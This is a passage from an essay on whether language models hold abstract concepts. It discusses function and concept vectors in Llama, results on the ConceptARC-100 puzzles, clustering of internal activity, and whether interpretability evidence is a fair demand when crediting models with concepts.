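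Researchers selected attention heads in two ways. To find the heads that drive the answers, they scrambled the examples in a prompt and checked which heads could restore the right answer when given activity from an intact prompt. To find the heads that track the concept, they looked for heads whose activity was similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, even if the prompts had different formats. The two methods picked almost entirely different heads. The top five from each method did not overlap in any model, and the top twenty had at most four heads in common.

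Adding up the activity of the heads that drive answers gives a "function vector", and doing the same for the heads that track the concept gives a "concept vector". The researchers added these vectors to a model as it processed a prompt that mixed English antonyms with translations into French. Without them, Llama 3.1 70B would normally begin a French translation after "salty" and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows what gained the most probability after they added a vector taken from antonym prompts in each format.

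| Format of the antonym prompts | With the function vector | With the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word lists | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French word lists | "su", presumably the start of "sucré", up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| English multiple choice | an opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vectors carried something like "antonym in French" or "antonym in a multiple-choice test", while the concept vectors carried something closer to "antonym". This example comes from one prompt, shown at the layer where each vector worked best. Across the experiments, concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects than function vectors.

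It is less clear that the models rely on the concept vectors in ordinary use. Adding a vector shows what it can do, and *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) reports the best results when concept vectors were added at ten times their normal strength. When the prompt contained no examples, concept vectors made the larger Llama model give the right antonym only 2% of the time, compared with 58% for function vectors. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads that track the concept may recognise it and pass it to other heads that carry out the task, or may be a backup that usually makes no difference. In the first case, the general concept helps to produce the answers, while in the second, the model has the concept in some sense but normally gets its answers another way.

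These results also suggest that the symbols "A" and "B" in Llama3-70B may not depend on the particular words in a prompt but may still depend on its format. Yang and colleagues found that their symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two measures. Function vectors for the same relation are nearly unrelated across formats. Running the copying experiment between two formats would test whether the symbols are also tied to format.

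The 2025 study also bears on the dispute about "next" in letter-string puzzles. The larger Llama model was 98% right on prompts such as "Monday → Tuesday" and their reverse, and 62% right at finding the item before or after a star in a row of symbols. But no head treated "next" as the same relation in both tasks. The highest score for "next" and "previous" was 0.16, while heads for relations such as "antonym" reached 0.75 on the same scale. The model also solved only 35% of letter-string puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, and none when ten or twenty of the alphabet's letters were out of place. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't extend what it knew to new alphabets because it lacked a reusable idea of "next".

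This is plausible, but their method can find only fairly simple patterns in the activity, and they accept that it could have missed a more complicated representation. Llama 3.1 was also much worse at these puzzles than GPT-4, so its failures don't show whether GPT-4 lacked the concept "next" or just had trouble counting. The same study also has evidence in the models' favour. On some questions that a model answered wrongly, its concept vector still matched the right relation, so the model had recognised the relation and gone wrong later.

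### ConceptARC-100 and the gap between one answer and ten

The most extensive comparison of scores with internal activity on ARC-style puzzles uses ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles from Mondorf and colleagues. Each puzzle has three worked pairs and ten test grids, up from three test grids in the original ConceptARC. Reviewers checked every puzzle and corrected those with an inconsistent or ambiguous rule.

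The team tested eight reasoning models with public weights. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did best, getting 63.5% of the grids right, followed by Google's Gemma-4-31B with 58.0% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with 45.4%. Qwen3.5-27B got 83% right on "Center" and 73% on "Above and Below", but only 36% on "Same and Different" and 33% on "Count".

Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%. The table compares these figures with two simple scenarios that would give the same overall accuracy.

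| | At least one grid right | All ten grids right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.2% | 23.2% |
| Every grid is an independent 63.5% chance | almost 100% | 1.1% |
| The model masters 63.5% of puzzles and fails the rest completely | 63.5% | 63.5% |

The actual results lie between the two. Successes cluster on certain puzzles far more than chance would allow, so the model was finding something that carried over from one grid to the next. But on most puzzles it got some grids right and others wrong. It may have found a rule that covers only some of the cases, or found the right rule and made mistakes applying it. A model that used the right rule but had a 10% chance of error on each grid would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

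Another experiment supports the partial-rules explanation, at least for a much smaller model. The researchers trained VARC, a network with 18 million adjustable numbers, on the three worked pairs from every puzzle. It got 17.6% of the test grids right and completed 2% of the puzzles. With 24 worked pairs per puzzle, it got 77.4% of the same grids right and completed 58.3% of the puzzles. The network could evidently carry out many of the rules, so its main difficulty had been learning them from three examples. It is uncertain whether Qwen3.5-27B had the same difficulty, because it had already been trained extensively before it was given the puzzles.

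Contamination may have inflated scores on the original ConceptARC. Qwen3.5-27B got 86.7% there and scored lower on the new puzzles, which Mondorf and colleagues judge to be no harder. The drop on "Count", from 91% to 33%, may be partly due to format, because the new puzzles show the count as stripes drawn over the original grid instead of as a separate bar. That format change doesn't explain the drop on "Same and Different", from 96% to 36%. The study compares models only with one another, not with people, so we can't tell how unusual it is to solve one grid of a puzzle and fail the next.

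### Puzzles grouped by what happens to the objects

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded each model's activity just after it had processed the three worked pairs, when it should have had enough information to find the rule. They then checked how often the activity for one puzzle was closer to the activity for another puzzle with the same label than to the activity for a puzzle with a different label. If the label made no difference, this would happen 50% of the time.

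They did this for four kinds of label. In a puzzle about recolouring the shapes inside a box, the concept is "inside", the action is recolouring, the selector is the part of the rule that picks out the shapes, and the layout is how the grid is arranged. Puzzles grouped mainly by layout in the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B and mainly by action in later layers. At the layer where grouping by action peaked, the figures were 73.4% for action, 64.5% for concept, 62.5% for layout and 57.7% for selector.

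Puzzles with the same action often look alike, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only comparisons between visually similar puzzles. The figure for action fell only slightly, to 71.6%, while a direct comparison of the grids' visual features gave about 60%. The model therefore seems to have grouped the puzzles by more than appearance.

All of this concerns whether the information is present in the models. Mondorf and colleagues call the link between these groups and the models' behaviour correlational, because they didn't test whether the models use the groups to produce an answer. They suggest moving the activity for one puzzle towards the group for another action and seeing whether the model then performs that action. Until someone tries this, we can't rule out that the groups play no part in the models' answers.

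### If a model's categories are not ours

Even if such an experiment showed that models treat these puzzles mainly as recolouring, moving or removing, they could still have a less prominent grouping by the designers' concept, "inside", as VARC did. There, puzzles about expanding the edges of shapes formed one large cluster, but within it, puzzles about shapes inside a region lay apart from puzzles about shapes outside.

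People might group the puzzles by action too. The person who matched nearly all the puzzles to the intended concepts chose from a list, with "Other" as an option. This shows that people can recognise the designers' categories, but not that they would come up with them. Without a list, someone sorting the puzzles into piles might well put all the recolouring puzzles together.

Qwen3.5-27B's 58% on "Inside and Outside" is an average over puzzles that require quite different actions. If the model usually succeeded when it had to recolour the enclosed shapes and failed when it had to count them, the 58% would partly measure counting. Each puzzle in ConceptARC-100 is labelled with its action, so a tester could compare scores for the same relation across several actions. A model that had learned the concept "inside" should pick out the right shapes whatever it then had to do with them.

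### Is internal evidence a fair demand?

We say that children have the concept "same" without examining their brains, and an odd brain scan would not change our minds. Requiring internal evidence from every model would therefore be a double standard unless we had a reason to treat models differently. The best reason is again that we lack background knowledge about models, and inspecting them can supply some of it.

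On this view, internal evidence is one more test result. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a model that passed but may have trained on similar items had a 60% chance of having the concept. Suppose a swap experiment would work as predicted 80% of the time if the model had the concept and 10% of the time if it didn't. A successful swap would multiply the odds by eight and raise the probability to about 92%. An independent new test of behaviour could raise it about as much, so there is no reason to insist on the swap. The swap is most useful when every available test of behaviour resembles something in the training data.

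Negative results from inside a model need more care, because it would be unfair to say that a model lacks a concept for failing a test that people have never taken. We don't know whether people would pass Lovering and Pavlick's causal test, or whether a bilingual person relies on the same brain activity for antonyms in a French word list and in an English exam. If people relied on different activity for the two tasks, we would probably conclude that having the concept doesn't require a single representation.

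It is also impractical to demand a complete account of a model, because leading teams that once aimed for one have turned to other goals. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, used to focus mainly on fully understanding their mechanisms, but has shifted over the past year towards research that it expects to help with safety within 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a similar move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. If we refused to credit a model with any concept until we had a complete account of the model, we might wait a very long time, even for models that have settled open problems in mathematics.

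The experiments on ABA patterns and antonyms show that testing how a model handles one rule is much more realistic, but this requires access to the model's internal activity. Outsiders have that access for models such as Llama and Qwen, but usually not for the strongest models.

Internal evidence may still become more important. Most of the evidence about unintended rules on ConceptARC came from asking models to state the rule they had found, and testers can learn less by asking when a model does more of the work without words. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.
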